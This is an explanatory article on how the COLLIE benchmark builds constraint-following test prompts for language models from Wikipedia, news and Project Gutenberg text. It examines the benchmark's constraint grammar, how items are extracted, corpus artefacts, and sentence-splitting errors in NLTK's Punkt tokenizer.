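# Building constraint-following tests for language models from public text corpora

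## What a corpus-derived constraint test is

A constraint-following test measures whether a language model can write text that meets exact conditions. The prompt states the conditions, such as the number of words or the word that must come last, and a program called the checker decides whether the model's text meets all of them. In a corpus-derived test, the designers take the numbers and words in the conditions from sentences and paragraphs in published encyclopedia articles, news stories or books, rather than making them up.

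The documentation of *COLLIE*, a Python package for building such tests, gives a very simple example. The prompt is "Please generate a sentence with exactly 5 words." Given the string "This is a good sentence.", the checker returns True if the required number is 5 and False if it is 4. There is no partial credit, so a sentence of six words fails just as a sentence of sixty does. The main result of such a test is the success rate, which is the share of outputs that pass.

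*Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?*, a survey by Gârbacea and Mei (2022), defines a constraint as a testable statement about a model's output, as opposed to its input. It distinguishes hard constraints, which an output either meets or does not, from soft constraints, which an output can meet to some degree, such as a required closeness in meaning to some keywords. A checker that returns only True or False needs hard constraints.

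Yao, Chen and colleagues built the package at Princeton University and used it to compile a test set, COLLIE-v1 (*COLLIE*, 2023). They objected that earlier tests each covered only one type of constraint, typically writing a sentence that contains certain words, and that GPT-4 could already do this easily. On COLLIE-v1, GPT-4 averaged 50.9 percent in July 2023. *LsrIF* (2026), a paper on improving how models follow logically structured instructions, still uses the set as one of its benchmarks.

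### The parts of an item

One prompt in COLLIE-v1 asks for a sentence with exactly 14 words, in which the 4th, 8th and 11th words are "concerns", "leanings" and "of". Behind it is a sentence from a news article about Donald Trump and the special counsel: "He also raised concerns about the political leanings of members of Mueller's team." (Most readers will count 13 words. COLLIE's word tokenizer, the program that splits a string into words, counts the 's of "Mueller's" separately.)

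The news sentence is the reference text. The pipeline extracted the target values from it, namely the number 14 and the three words. Replacing these values with blanks gives the constraint structure, "a sentence with exactly x words, in which the 4th, 8th and 11th words are u, v and w". The positions 4, 8 and 11 are part of the structure and stay the same across prompts, while the length and the words change. Filling in the blanks turns the structure into a constraint. An item consists of the prompt, its target values and the reference text, but the model sees only the prompt.

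Two reference texts can yield the same values, in which case their items share a prompt. For example, "decaffeinated" and "andouillettes" both have 13 letters, and each produces an item that asks for a word with at least 13 characters. This is why COLLIE-v1 has 2,080 items but only 1,435 different prompts.

### Why the values come from real text

Yao and colleagues see two problems with filling the blanks with random numbers and words, although it would be much less work. Some values make the constraints impossible to satisfy. For example, no grammatical English sentence has two words and begins with "The". Other values can be satisfied, but only by text that is very unlikely to turn up in ordinary discourse, such as a sentence of 1,928 words.

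Impossible prompts would distort the score, and the distortion would be hard to correct afterwards. The checker counts words and compares strings but doesn't check grammar, so it would accept "The cat." as a two-word sentence beginning with "The". A model that wrote only grammatical sentences would therefore fail the item. Implausible prompts are a problem because failing to write a 1,928-word sentence is little evidence of how a model handles requests that people might actually make.

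Yao and colleagues claim that taking target values from a corpus guarantees that each constraint has at least one natural-language string that satisfies it, and that the values follow a plausible distribution, the one found in the corpus.

For the first guarantee, let *s* be a string from the corpus and let *f* be the procedure that reads off the values for some constraint structure. The pipeline sets the target values to *v* = *f*(*s*), so *s* satisfies the resulting constraint by construction. For the second, suppose the pipeline draws strings at random. The chance of getting a value *v* is then the share of corpus strings for which *f*(*s*) = *v*, so common sentence lengths come up often and a length of 1,928 hardly ever does.

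The length 14 and the words "concerns", "leanings" and "of" also fit one another, because they all come from one sentence. This matters more as constraints get more complicated. A designer who drew the length from one list and the words from another could easily ask for an eleven-word sentence that ends in "the".

Both guarantees vary in strength, and the first depends on the quality of the reference text. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024) concede in the conference version of *COLLIE* that stray text left in the corpora "might lead to unnatural reference texts or constraints". One Wikipedia item asks for a paragraph of exactly three sentences without the words "be", "this" and "and". Its reference text is a citation from an article about a moth, consisting of the species name, a database name and "With images." So a solution exists, but it is not a normal paragraph.

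The second guarantee has two gaps. The first involves forbidden words, which the program can't read off a text as it can a length, because every text lacks nearly every word. The designers instead write a short list of candidates, such as "the", "and" and "of", and the program tries each of them against the corpus string. The string still proves that the constraint is satisfiable, but the candidates are the designers' own choice. The second gap involves single words, whose target values come from an English word list that contains each word once, however rarely people use it. "Andouillettes" is therefore as likely to be selected as "decaffeinated", although the two words are not equally common in running text.

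A model may not give a natural answer even when one exists. When Yao and colleagues asked for words with particular letters in particular positions, GPT-4 made up the word "coordinasor".

### Count and position

COLLIE's constraint structures are formulas in a small formal grammar, a set of rules for combining symbols. The grammar is based on the idea that many conditions on a text concern either the number of units of some kind or what appears at a certain position. The units come at five levels: character, word, sentence, paragraph and passage. The symbol ξ stands for the whole text that the model writes.

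A count constraint compares a number of units with a target, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. It has two forms:

- `count(ξ, word, "happy") ≤ 3` means that the text contains the word "happy" at most three times. A demand that a word appear at all is a count above 0, and a ban on it is a count of 0.
- `count(ξ, char, sentence) = 50` has a second level where the first form has a string. It means that each sentence of the text has exactly 50 characters.

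A position constraint picks out one unit and requires it to equal, or not to equal, a string. For example, `pos(ξ, word, 3) = "happy"` requires the third word to be "happy". Negative numbers count from the end, so −1 is the last unit. Positions can be nested, so `pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), sentence, -1)` is the last sentence of the third paragraph.

A full specification names the level of the text to be written and joins any number of these base constraints with ∧ ("and") or ∨ ("or"). The prompt with "concerns" comes out as:

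```
level(ξ) = sentence
  ∧ count(ξ, word, sentence) = 14
  ∧ pos(ξ, word, 4)  = "concerns"
  ∧ pos(ξ, word, 8)  = "leanings"
  ∧ pos(ξ, word, 11) = "of"
```

This formula does not cover meaning, topic or good English. COLLIE-v1 uses only counts and positions, but the grammar can be extended. The conference version adds parts of speech, so a constraint can require the third word to be a verb.

### The thirteen structures

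Yao and colleagues chose 13 structures to cover different lengths of text and both kinds of base constraint. Three are for single words, four for sentences, five for paragraphs and one for passages.

| Level | Name | What the model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Word | word01 | a word with at least x letters |
| | word02 | a word with exactly x letters and certain letters at certain positions |
| | word03 | a word with at most x letters and a certain last letter |
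| Sentence | sent01 | a sentence with exactly x characters, spaces included |
| | sent02 | a sentence with exactly x words and certain words at certain positions |
| | sent03 | a sentence with at least x words, none longer than y characters |
| | sent04 | a sentence containing certain words |
| Paragraph | para01 | a paragraph in which every sentence begins with a certain word |
| | para02 | a paragraph with at least x sentences and without certain words |
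| | para03 | a paragraph with exactly x sentences, each of y to z words |
| | para04 | a paragraph with at least x sentences, each of at least y words |
| | para05 | a paragraph with exactly x sentences that end in certain words, in order |
| Passage | pass01 | a passage with x paragraphs that end in certain sentences, in order |

These are the forms as the paper lists them, but the released prompts sometimes differ in detail. For example, the released para02 prompts ask for an exact number of sentences, whereas the paper's list gives a minimum.

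The structures expected to be most demanding were those that combine counting with positions: word02, word03, sent02, para05 and pass01. Gârbacea and Mei point out that standard models generate text from left to right, one piece at a time, which makes it hard to meet a requirement at an arbitrary later position. To place "leanings" eighth, a writer has to steer the first seven words toward it.

The grammar lets a designer combine any number of base constraints, but each of the 13 structures is a fixed combination. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) identifies this as a limitation. COLLIE shows that combining constraints makes them harder to satisfy, but it does not vary their number step by step, so it cannot measure how success falls as constraints are added.

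### From document to prompt

Once the designers have written down a structure, the pipeline turns documents into items in eight steps.

1. Load. The program reads a document, which may be a Wikipedia article, a news story or a book from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts.
2. Cut. It splits the document into paragraphs at line breaks. For sentence-level structures it then splits the paragraphs into sentences with NLTK, a Python library for language processing.
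3. Filter. It throws out strings that look like something other than prose, such as captions, copyright notices and headings. The filters differ from corpus to corpus.
4. Clean. It strips leftover formatting from the strings that survive, for example the asterisks that mark bold type.
5. Assemble passages. For pass01 only, it joins as many consecutive surviving paragraphs as it can. A single discarded paragraph therefore ends one passage and starts another.
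6. Extract values. It measures each string against the constraint structure and records the values that make the structure true of that string.
7. Sample. It keeps a random selection of the values, at most 100 for each structure and corpus. Random selection also comes in earlier, in the choice of documents and of strings within them.
8. Write the prompt. A set of rules translates the constraint into an English instruction that begins "Please generate a".

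Single words take a shorter route, from the word list straight to step 6, with no filtering or cleaning.

Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can end up in a prompt. If the program cuts a sentence in the wrong place, the fragment's length and last word can become target values, and no later step compares them with the original document.

People have to catch such mistakes, so the pipeline is less automatic than its description suggests. Yao and colleagues say that only the choice of constraint structures involves manual effort. But they also report reviewing sampled values alongside their reference texts, five at a time. When they found systematic faults, they changed the filters and reran the extraction. They went through the examples for para02, para03 and pass01 by hand.

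Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built their benchmark, IFEval, without a source corpus. They wrote 25 instruction templates with slots for values and attached one to three of them at random to each base request. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the rest, before checking and editing the 541 prompts one by one. IFEval thus depends on inspection to ensure that its constraints are compatible, while COLLIE has a reference text that shows they can be met together. IFEval's prompts also specify a subject, such as who built the first artificial ice rink, whereas COLLIE's 14-word sentence may be about anything. *FireBench* (2026), a benchmark for business uses of language models, groups IFEval and COLLIE together as tests of mainly linguistic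 or stylistic constraints, as distinct from the strict output formats that business software needs.

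## The source corpora: Wikipedia, news and public-domain books

COLLIE's pipeline loads documents that other people have already converted to plain text. Wikipedia's editors write in a markup language, news sites publish web pages, and most of Project Gutenberg's books began on paper. Yao and colleagues downloaded ready-made text versions of all three. Mistakes in this conversion (upstream extraction) can end up in the target values because the pipeline measures only the text file.

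Wikipedia was chosen for its diverse subject matter, CC-News for its interviews, popular culture and current events, and Project Gutenberg for its variety of styles and periods. The items about single words come from a list of English words.

| Source | One document | Size | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | an article | 6,458,670 articles | as of March 2022 |
| CC-News | the text of a page on a news site | 708,241 articles | January 2017 to December 2019 |
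| Project Gutenberg | a text file, usually a book | over 50,000 files | files up to June 2016, mostly of much older works |
| Word list | a word | not stated | undated |

### Wikipedia and its missing templates

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, regularly publishes all the articles in bulk as a "dump". The text in a dump is wikitext, the markup that editors type. Double square brackets make a link, and double curly brackets call a template, a small program that produces text. For example, an editor types a "convert" template with the numbers 500 and 1000, and the reader sees "500 and 1,000 grams (1 and 2 lb)".

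COLLIE uses Hugging Face's version of the March 2022 dump. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing models and datasets. According to its *Dataset Card for Wikipedia*, a script parses each article with the Python tool mwparserfromhell, then strips the markup and unwanted sections such as references. An earlier version of that script, in Hugging Face's *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.6.0)*, has rules for removing footnotes, tables, images and the templates that print reference lists.

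Other templates are a harder problem, because their output isn't in the wikitext. A user named Jérôme raised this in *Missing important parts of text (at least in 20231101.fr)*, a discussion of the November 2023 release. In the French article on Valentine's Day, a sentence that should begin "At the beginning of the 15th century" had lost the century, which an editor had entered as a template. The maintainers replied that they had removed all templates because templates are hard to parse and differ between languages. A contributor from Wikimedia defended the choice, saying that most templates contain no prose and that, for training language models, it was better to lose some useful content than to let in odd fragments.

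Lost template content can also distort the constraints in a test. Without its template, the sentence about cabbages reads "A cabbage generally weighs between", which cuts it from 13 words to 5 and makes "between" its last word. If this fragment appeared in a reference text for para05, the prompt would require a sentence ending in "between", which is hard to write naturally, but the program would still record that a solution exists.

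That discussion is about a later release, but COLLIE's items show the same kind of damage. One item requires a sentence with exactly 99 characters. Its reference text, an entry for a German book in the article "Weimar Classicism", ends "1999, ." and is probably missing an ISBN, which editors often enter through a template. The stray space and full stop count toward the 99. The harm is small here because a 99-character sentence is a reasonable request wherever the number came from, but a damaged sentence is more likely to spoil a constraint that takes its words from it.

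Lists left in a corpus can be mistaken for sentences. The article "Apex" is a disambiguation page, which lists things that share a name. COLLIE's reference text joins three of its entries, one for a gaming tournament and two for video games, into a single sentence. The resulting prompt requires a sentence containing "2019", "focusing" and "by".

Newer releases fix much of this by starting from the HTML that Wikipedia's servers produce after running the templates. Penedo's *FineWiki* (2025) uses pages from August 2025, including 6,614,655 in English. It leaves out disambiguation pages, so "Apex" would be gone, and most sections of references and external links. It keeps headings and lists, as well as the tables and formulas that the 2023 release removed. This extra material is useful for training a model, but anyone who wants only sentences has to filter it out.

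A script named *wikipedia.py* also works from HTML, but it keeps only the text inside paragraphs and excludes lists, tables, headings and formulas. This suits a constraint test better, although a sentence with a formula in the middle would still be missing the formula.

A third option is to keep every part of an article and label it by type. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, updated in May 2026, covers 7.6 million English articles and stores paragraphs, lists, tables and references separately. A designer can select the paragraphs instead of guessing from punctuation which strings are prose.

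### News pages and what counts as news

CC-News comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web and makes the copies public. Web pages surround articles with menus, advertisements, captions and links to other stories, so a program has to separate out the article's text. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CC-News*, a tool called news-please did this. The tool's language labels were somewhat unreliable, so the people who prepared the dataset ran a second check and kept only articles that scored at least 80 percent for being English.

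The card's sample record, a story about the singer Billie Joe Armstrong from a radio station's website, shows the limits of the extraction. The article text opens with the reporter's byline, and a few lines later it includes a link to another story, "Related: Billie Joe Armstrong Wins #TBT with Childhood Studio Photo". A program that splits text at line breaks would treat both as paragraphs.

In other cases the extraction joins text that should be separate. The reference text for a COLLIE item about a collision between galaxies begins with a picture caption and its credit line. The name of the picture's creator runs straight into the opening of the article, "An international team of astronomers".

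Lost line breaks can also run words together. One paragraph of a press release from the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian contains "patientvisits", "remotelyand", "apersonalized", "andstep-by-step", "flowthat" and "roomthat". Presumably a line ended between each pair of words, and some program deleted the break without adding a space.

The item built on this paragraph requires four sentences ending in "possible", "online", "app" and "visit". By luck, none of the six joins falls at the end of a sentence, so the constraint was unaffected. If the pipeline had used the paragraph for para03, which limits the number of words per sentence, it would have counted two words too few in both the third and fourth sentences. COLLIE's news filters check for web addresses, captions, copyright notices and strings without sentences, so the paragraph passed.

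The press release also raises the question of what "news" means in a web crawl. The dataset contains whatever appeared on the sites that the crawler visited, and some of that is not reporting:

| Title of the source page | Kind of text | What the item asks for |
|---|---|---|
| "CA San Diego CA Zone Forecast" | weather bulletin | three paragraphs, each ending in "Light winds" |
| "Equifax, Inc. (EFX) Given a $127.00 Price Target at Wells Fargo & Company" | stock-market notice | a 15-word sentence with "12", "89.59" and "12" as its 4th, 8th and 11th words |
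| "Global Water and Wastewater Treatment Chemicals Market 2017 ..." | notice for a market report | three sentences of 12 to 17 words |
| "Wellness has a new face - Say hello to Aquafina Vitamin Splash" | drinks advertisement | three paragraphs with set endings, the last being "Your body will thank you!" |
| "Goldwood Ply the Best Plywood Manufacturers in India" | company promotion | four paragraphs with set endings |

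In a sample of 100 COLLIE-v1 items, 28 draw on CC-News, and six of those come from the five pages above and the hospital's press release. The sample is small, but it suggests that such texts are not rare.

Whether these texts spoil the test depends on the constraint. A request for three sentences of 12 to 17 words is sensible even if it comes from a notice about water-treatment chemicals. The Equifax item is stranger, because few sentences outside stock-market notices have "89.59" in the middle and "12" on either side. The plywood item is worse, because the model has to reproduce an unfinished sentence. One of the required endings breaks off at "our no compromise action to make GOLDWOOD".

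### Books from Project Gutenberg

Volunteers for Project Gutenberg scan or type out printed books and correct the text. COLLIE takes these texts from *Gutenberg, dammit* (2018), a collection of every plain-text file in the library up to June 2016. Each document is one file, usually a whole book but sometimes a single issue of a magazine, such as *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine* for April 1852.

The collection's maker removed the standard notices that Project Gutenberg puts at the start and end of each file, with code from an earlier research project called GutenTag. The documentation advises users to check important files for themselves, and there are several reasons to do so:

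- Some books exist mainly in another format, such as HTML. Their text file may be a stub that only tells the reader to look elsewhere, and the collection does not systematically exclude these.
- A text file stores letters as numbers, and the key to them (the encoding) is sometimes wrong in the library's records. The build program then guesses the encoding, and drops the file if no guess works. A wrong guess that happens to work would leave wrong characters in the text.
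- The collection isn't limited to English. Each record normally has a language field, so a designer can select by it. Yao and colleagues list no language filter for these books, although all the Gutenberg items in the sample of 100 are in English.

Language Log, a blog about linguistics, adds that Project Gutenberg contains many duplicate works that a program can't easily detect, and that some files preserve the hyphenation of the printed edition. COLLIE replaces single line breaks with spaces, so a word hyphenated across two lines would become two pieces, which affects counting.

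Other oddities came from the books themselves. Nineteenth-century writers often concealed a name with a dash, and the magazine issue from 1852 mentions a pension for "Lord S----". The resulting prompt asks for a sentence whose 4th, 8th and 11th words are "pension", "a-year" and "S". A volume of poetical quotations prints the poet's name after each extract, and the program treated these names as sentences, so the model must write four paragraphs that end in "T. CAMPBELL", "A. POPE", "J. BEATTIE" and "A. COLES".

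### The word list

Yao and colleagues took the word list from the web and used it unfiltered. It includes everyday words such as "negotiator", but also "andouillettes" (French tripe sausages), "teleferiques" (cable cars) and "passifloraceae" (the passion-flower family, normally written with a capital).

A rare word causes no problem in word01. "Passifloraceae" yields a request for a word with at least 14 characters, and many common words meet that. In word02, the reference word may be one of very few solutions. "Teleferiques" yields a request for a 12-letter word whose 4th, 8th and 11th letters are "e", "i" and "e". An English speaker who counts letters well could still fail this because the word that fits is obscure.

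Yao and colleagues also used the list in a separate analysis to check whether the words models produced were real. They found it incomplete and added eight words by hand, including "antidisestablishmentarianism" and the more doubtful "procrastinatrix". The list omits too many real words to serve as a dictionary, and it also includes too many uncommon words to be a good source of ordinary vocabulary.

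### What the choice of corpora fixes in advance

You can tell when a constraint's source text was written mainly if the constraint quotes words. One prompt asks for a sentence containing "Amal", "became" and "Meghan", from an article about Meghan Markle's wedding hair. Another requires a sentence ending in "2021/2022", the school year for which a Wikipedia article gave a school's fees. Nothing in the three corpora is later than March 2022. Constraints made only of numbers seem much less dated. A reader couldn't tell that a request for exactly 83 characters comes from a novel by Margaret Oliphant, who died in 1897.

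Spaces separate most English words, so "the 8th word" is fairly clear, apart from cases like the 's in "Mueller's". Chinese has no such spaces, so a test in Chinese would first need a rule for where words end. Finding source text in other languages is less of an obstacle, since *FineWiki* covers 325 languages.

Genre affects the numbers. In COLLIE's data, passages from Project Gutenberg average 11.8 paragraphs and those from Wikipedia average 6.1. All three corpora also consist of published writing, with hardly any private letters, chat messages or office email. The values that Yao and colleagues call plausible are therefore plausible specifically for encyclopedia articles, web news and old books. Models may also remember these texts from training.

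Yao and colleagues found, however, that a model's success rate on a given structure was much the same whichever of the three corpora supplied the values. They conclude that following the logic of a constraint matters more than the particular values. This suggests that swapping Wikipedia for news would change the scores little, but it doesn't show what would happen with kinds of writing that none of the three contains.

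### Licences

COLLIE-v1 includes its reference texts, so anyone who shares the dataset also shares pieces of the corpora. Most of Wikipedia's text is under two licences, the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (version 3.0 for the 2022 dump) and the GNU Free Documentation License. The first allows reuse if the user credits the source and shares adaptations on the same terms. Wikimedia Enterprise stores the licence and exact revision with every article, which makes the source easier to credit.

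The licensing of the news articles is less clear. Hugging Face lists CC-News's licence as "unknown", and Yao and colleagues refer readers to Common Crawl's terms of use.

Yao and colleagues describe all the Gutenberg documents as in the public domain in the United States, but the documentation of *Gutenberg, dammit* warns that some are not and tells users to check the copyright field of each work they plan to use.

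## Cutting documents into passages, paragraphs and sentences

The pipeline receives an article or a book as one long string of characters, so before it can count the sentences in a paragraph, it has to find where the paragraph begins and ends and which full stops end a sentence. COLLIE finds paragraphs by looking for line breaks, and sentences by using a program called Punkt. Both methods make mistakes, and some of these have reached the prompts.

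### Paragraphs

Text files mark the end of a line with an invisible character called a newline, and two newlines in a row make a blank line. The three corpora use newlines differently, so Yao and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each.

| Corpus | A new paragraph starts after | Newlines left inside a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | a blank line | become spaces |
| Wikipedia | a blank line | the program deletes everything before the first one |
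| CC-News | any newline | none |

Gutenberg's text files are usually hard-wrapped, with a newline after about every 70 characters, even in the middle of a sentence. Splitting at every newline would turn each line into a paragraph, so the program splits only at blank lines. It then replaces the remaining newlines with spaces, because deleting them would run words together, as in the hospital's press release. The newlines can't stay either, because pass01 quotes whole sentences from the corpus. If a quoted sentence contained a newline, an exact comparison would reject a model's answer that copied every word correctly but put the sentence on one line.

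The lines of a poem are short on purpose, and the rule turns them into prose. For example, one item asks for three sentences of 10 to 17 words each, and its reference text is a rhyming stanza from a book by Elizabeth Bisland. The request is still reasonable because it uses only the number of sentences and their word counts.

A blank line can also fall inside a sentence. One reference text, from *The Inheritors* by Joseph Conrad and Ford Madox Ford, ends with "I remember that she said, at some point," presumably because the book puts her words on a new line.

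In the Wikipedia files, a single newline separates a section heading from the first paragraph of its section, so the program deletes any text before the first newline. Yao and colleagues found that such text was almost always a heading. However, the rule removes only one line. A passage about a program called Visual Intercept contains a paragraph that begins "1.x Intercept 1.0 was released in 1996." The "1.x" is probably a subheading that stood below another heading. This did no harm because pass01 takes only the last sentence of each paragraph, but para01 takes first words and could have required sentences beginning with "1.x". The rule would also delete a sentence that introduced a list if only a single newline separated the two.

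In CC-News, every line counts as a paragraph. The San Diego weather bulletin became a three-paragraph passage because it had one line each for tonight, Monday and Monday night. Three bullet points from a basketball scouting report became another three-paragraph passage.

### Passages

For pass01, the program joins consecutive paragraphs that survive the non-prose filter, with a blank line between them. If a document has nine paragraphs, p1 to p9, and the filter discards p4, the program produces two passages, (p1, p2, p3) and (p5, p6, p7, p8, p9). Joining p3 to p5 would leave a gap in the text. The program also drops passages of only one paragraph, so if the filter had discarded p2 instead of p4, it would have dropped p1 too.

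Passage length therefore depends on how much the filter discards. A rough model is a very long document in which the filter discards each paragraph independently with probability *q*. Unbroken runs of surviving paragraphs then average 1/*q* paragraphs, or 1 + 1/*q* if runs of only one paragraph are excluded. With those excluded, the average is 11 paragraphs if the filter discards one in ten, and 6 if it discards one in five.

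The averages, 11.8 for Project Gutenberg and 6.1 for Wikipedia, depend on the filter as well as on how novelists and encyclopedia editors write, and a stricter filter would lower both. The discard rates can't be inferred from these averages, because most articles are much shorter than books, which limits their passages, and because captions or list entries tend to come in clusters.

The passages in the prompts are shorter still, with three or four paragraphs in each of the 15 passage items in the sample of 100. COLLIE lets a designer restrict target values to a range, which probably explains these lengths. If so, discarding a paragraph can create an item. The nine-paragraph document would be too long intact, but without p4 it supplies the passage (p1, p2, p3), which fits the range.

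### How Punkt reads a full stop

Yao and colleagues split paragraphs into sentences with NLTK's sentence tokenizer. NLTK's recommended sentence tokenizer is Punkt, which Kiss and Strunk (2006) introduced in *Unsupervised Multilingual Sentence Boundary Detection*.

Splitting text into sentences is difficult because a full stop may end a sentence, mark an abbreviation or do both. Kiss and Strunk find the abbreviations first, since most of the remaining full stops are then easy to classify. A fixed list would soon be out of date because writers keep inventing abbreviations, so their system, Punkt, learns them from unlabelled text. It looks for three signs: an abbreviation nearly always has a full stop after it, is usually short, and often has full stops inside it, as "U.S.A." does.

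Punkt combines these signs into a score for each word *w* that ever appears before a full stop:

```
score(w) = L × e^(−n) × (k + 1) × n^(−m)
```

- *L* measures how much better the evidence fits the hypothesis that a full stop follows *w* 99 percent of the time than the hypothesis that it follows *w* only as often as it follows words in general.
- *n* is the number of characters in *w*, leaving out full stops.
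- *k* is the number of full stops inside *w*.
- *m* is the number of times *w* appears without a full stop after it.

A word that scores at least 0.3 counts as an abbreviation. In a sample from the *Wall Street Journal*, "vt" (for Vermont) and "ounces" each appeared four times, always before a full stop, so both had an *L* of 22.46. The two-letter "vt" scored 22.46 × e^(−2) = 3.04. "Ounces" has six letters and scored 0.06, so Punkt correctly treated it as an ordinary word that ended four sentences.

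The final factor divides the score by *n* every time the word appears without a full stop. This keeps out common words that often end sentences, but it also causes errors. For example, Punkt may miss "in." as an abbreviation for "inch" because the preposition "in" is so common.

Punkt then treats a full stop after an ordinary word as the end of a sentence, even if the next word begins with a lower-case letter. After an abbreviation, it looks for evidence that a new sentence is starting. One sign is a capital letter on a word that is normally lower case in the training text. Another is a capitalised word that often begins sentences. In the Visual Intercept passage, the tokenizer correctly separated a sentence ending in "Elsinore Technologies Inc." from the next one, which begins with "Visual".

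Punkt treats single letters specially because they are often initials. It joins an initial to the next word if the two occur together unusually often. It also joins them if the next word is always capitalized, on the assumption that it is a surname.

Punkt relies on punctuation, so it can't separate list entries that have none. This is why the entries in the "Apex" item run together. The only full stop in that text, in "Super Smash Bros.", marks an abbreviation but also falls at the end of an entry. The tokenizer evidently recognised the abbreviation, so it didn't split the text there.

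### How often it goes wrong

Kiss and Strunk marked the correct sentence boundaries by hand in several collections of text and counted how many full stops Punkt misjudged. The English results differ by genre:

| Test text | Full stops that mark an abbreviation | Errors if every full stop ends a sentence | Punkt's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 27.05% | 25.60% | 1.65% |
| Brown corpus (news, science and fiction) | 10.21% | 9.83% | 1.02% |
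| Edgar Allan Poe, from Project Gutenberg | 5.33% | 5.03% | 0.80% |

Financial news is the hardest of the three to split into sentences because it has the most abbreviations. Poe's stories are easier, and a program that split them at every full stop would be right about 95 percent of the time.

These percentages are per full stop, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in a paragraph is higher. If the error rate is 1 percent, a paragraph with four full stops has a 1 − 0.99⁴ chance of containing a mistake, or about 4 percent.

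COLLIE's error rate could be higher than the table suggests, because Kiss and Strunk had Punkt learn abbreviations from the same text it then split. NLTK supplies models already trained on other text. Its documentation warns that these may be unsuitable and recommends training on text similar to the text being split. Yao and colleagues don't mention doing this.

Kiss and Strunk tested Punkt with 1,537 abbreviations from a dictionary in place of the ones it had learned. The error rate rose from 1.65 to 5.33 percent on the *Wall Street Journal* and from 1.02 to 2.53 percent on the Brown corpus. A ready-made model has a similar weakness with abbreviations that weren't in its training text.

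Adding a list of abbreviations to the learned ones lowered the two error rates slightly, to 1.58 and 0.92 percent. Kiss and Strunk first had to remove entries that looked like ordinary words, because leaving them in made the results worse.

Other programs have done better on newspaper text. The documentation of a Python package, *Sentence boundary detection*, reports an error rate of 0.25 percent on the *Wall Street Journal* and puts the usual rate for English newswire at 1 to 3 percent. Some newer segmenters don't need punctuation, and a designer can adapt them to a corpus with a small number of hand-split examples, such as 64. That could suit old novels, which are punctuated differently from newspapers.

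A sentence splitter with a low error rate on the *Wall Street Journal* may make more errors on Wikipedia or Victorian fiction. Read, Dridan and colleagues (2012) complained in *Sentence Boundary Detection* that earlier results were hard to compare or reproduce, and that little was known about how performance varied with genre.

### Four misread texts

One prompt for pass01 comes from a story by the Victorian novelist Ouida, in which a paragraph begins "The Hon. Val went, the waxlight she carried shedding a paler shade". The tokenizer treated the full stop in "Hon." (short for "Honourable") as the end of a sentence, so the prompt requires a paragraph whose last sentence begins "Val went".

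A model could work with this as the start of a sentence. But besides shortening the quotation, the error let in a passage that would not otherwise have qualified. The released pass01 prompts also require every paragraph to have at least two sentences. Ouida's whole paragraph is a single sentence, but the program counted "The Hon." as another.

The second misread text is a Wikipedia paragraph about the Egyptian goddess Neith. It reads as four sentences, but the prompt built on it asks for five. The likely culprit is the phrase "this association with water, i.e. the Nile". Several pieces of evidence support this:

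- The paragraph has no question marks or exclamation marks. Apart from the four full stops that end its sentences, the only one with a space after it is in "i.e.", so no other split could plausibly produce the fifth sentence.
- The small "t" of "the Nile" would not have prevented a split, because Punkt ignores capitalisation after a word that it considers ordinary.
- A programmer's forum question, *nltk sentence tokenizer not working correctly*, shows the same behaviour. The tokenizer split "real-time i.e. reasoning etc." after "i.e.", even though "reasoning" has a small letter.

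Running COLLIE's exact version of the tokenizer on the paragraph is the only way to be certain, but another explanation seems unlikely.

Learning from the corpus would probably have prevented this error. In Kiss and Strunk's newspaper sample, a word that is always followed by a full stop gains about 5.6 points of *L* each time it appears. "I.e." has two letters and one internal full stop, so a single appearance would give it a score of 5.6 × e^(−2) × 2, or about 1.5, which is five times the threshold. "Hon." would need to appear twice to pass the threshold.

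A designer could also add both abbreviations by hand. Apache's list of *nonbreaking prefixes*, words after which a full stop does not end a sentence, contains "Hon" and "i.e". The programmer on the forum added "i.e." to Punkt's list and saw no improvement, probably because Punkt stores abbreviations without the final full stop.

Punkt can also count too few sentences. The paragraph from *The Inheritors* has six, including the unfinished one at the end, but its prompt specifies five. The paragraph contains the text "what she did or I. I have an idea". Punkt treats "I." as a possible initial. The next word, "I", is always capitalized in English, so Punkt's rule treats it as a surname and joins the two sentences. Ignoring the unfinished sentence would also give five, but COLLIE counts unfinished sentences elsewhere, as in the plywood item.

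The last case is debatable. A reference text from the novel *Artist and Model* reads: "But what? Come, speak out. Ah! this portrait. Whose is it?" The target is five sentences, so "Ah!" counts as one. Many readers would count four, because older books often put an exclamation mark in the middle of a sentence. Kiss and Strunk's error rates don't cover such cases, because they scored only full stops, considering exclamation and question marks less ambiguous.

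Of the 100 sampled items, 41 ask for an exact number of sentences. That number is clearly wrong for the reference text in two of the 41, about 5 percent, and debatable in one more. The 5 percent error rate is close to the 4 percent calculated above, but the sample is too small to say much more.

Splitting dialogue into sentences can also put the opening quotation mark in one sentence and the closing mark in another. A sentence from the novel *Hard Pressed* ends in `against you."` with no opening mark. It has 12 words, but the word tokenizer counts the stray mark as a word, so the prompt requires 13.

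### Why the checker misses these errors

Running every reference text through the checker would not reveal such mistakes. Each reference text satisfies its constraint by construction, which requires the extractor and the checker to count it in the same way. If *f* is the program that counts sentences, testing the reference text *s* only compares *f*(*s*) with itself. The result is True however badly *f* counts, which is why the Neith paragraph passes as five sentences.

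A wrong number in the prompt usually does little damage. A model asked for five sentences can write five ordinary ones, and the checker will count five. The bigger problem is that the checker may miscount the sentences in the model's answer. If one of those five sentences contained "i.e.", the checker would probably count six and fail a correct answer. It would also pass a four-sentence answer that contained one "i.e.". Models can easily meet most of these constraints without abbreviations, so such cases may be uncommon, but Yao and colleagues don't report how often they occur.

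Errors in quoted text are easier to spot than wrong numbers, because the prompt displays the text. A reader can compare "Val went" with Ouida's paragraph and see what happened, but the incorrect number 5 looks the same as a correct one.

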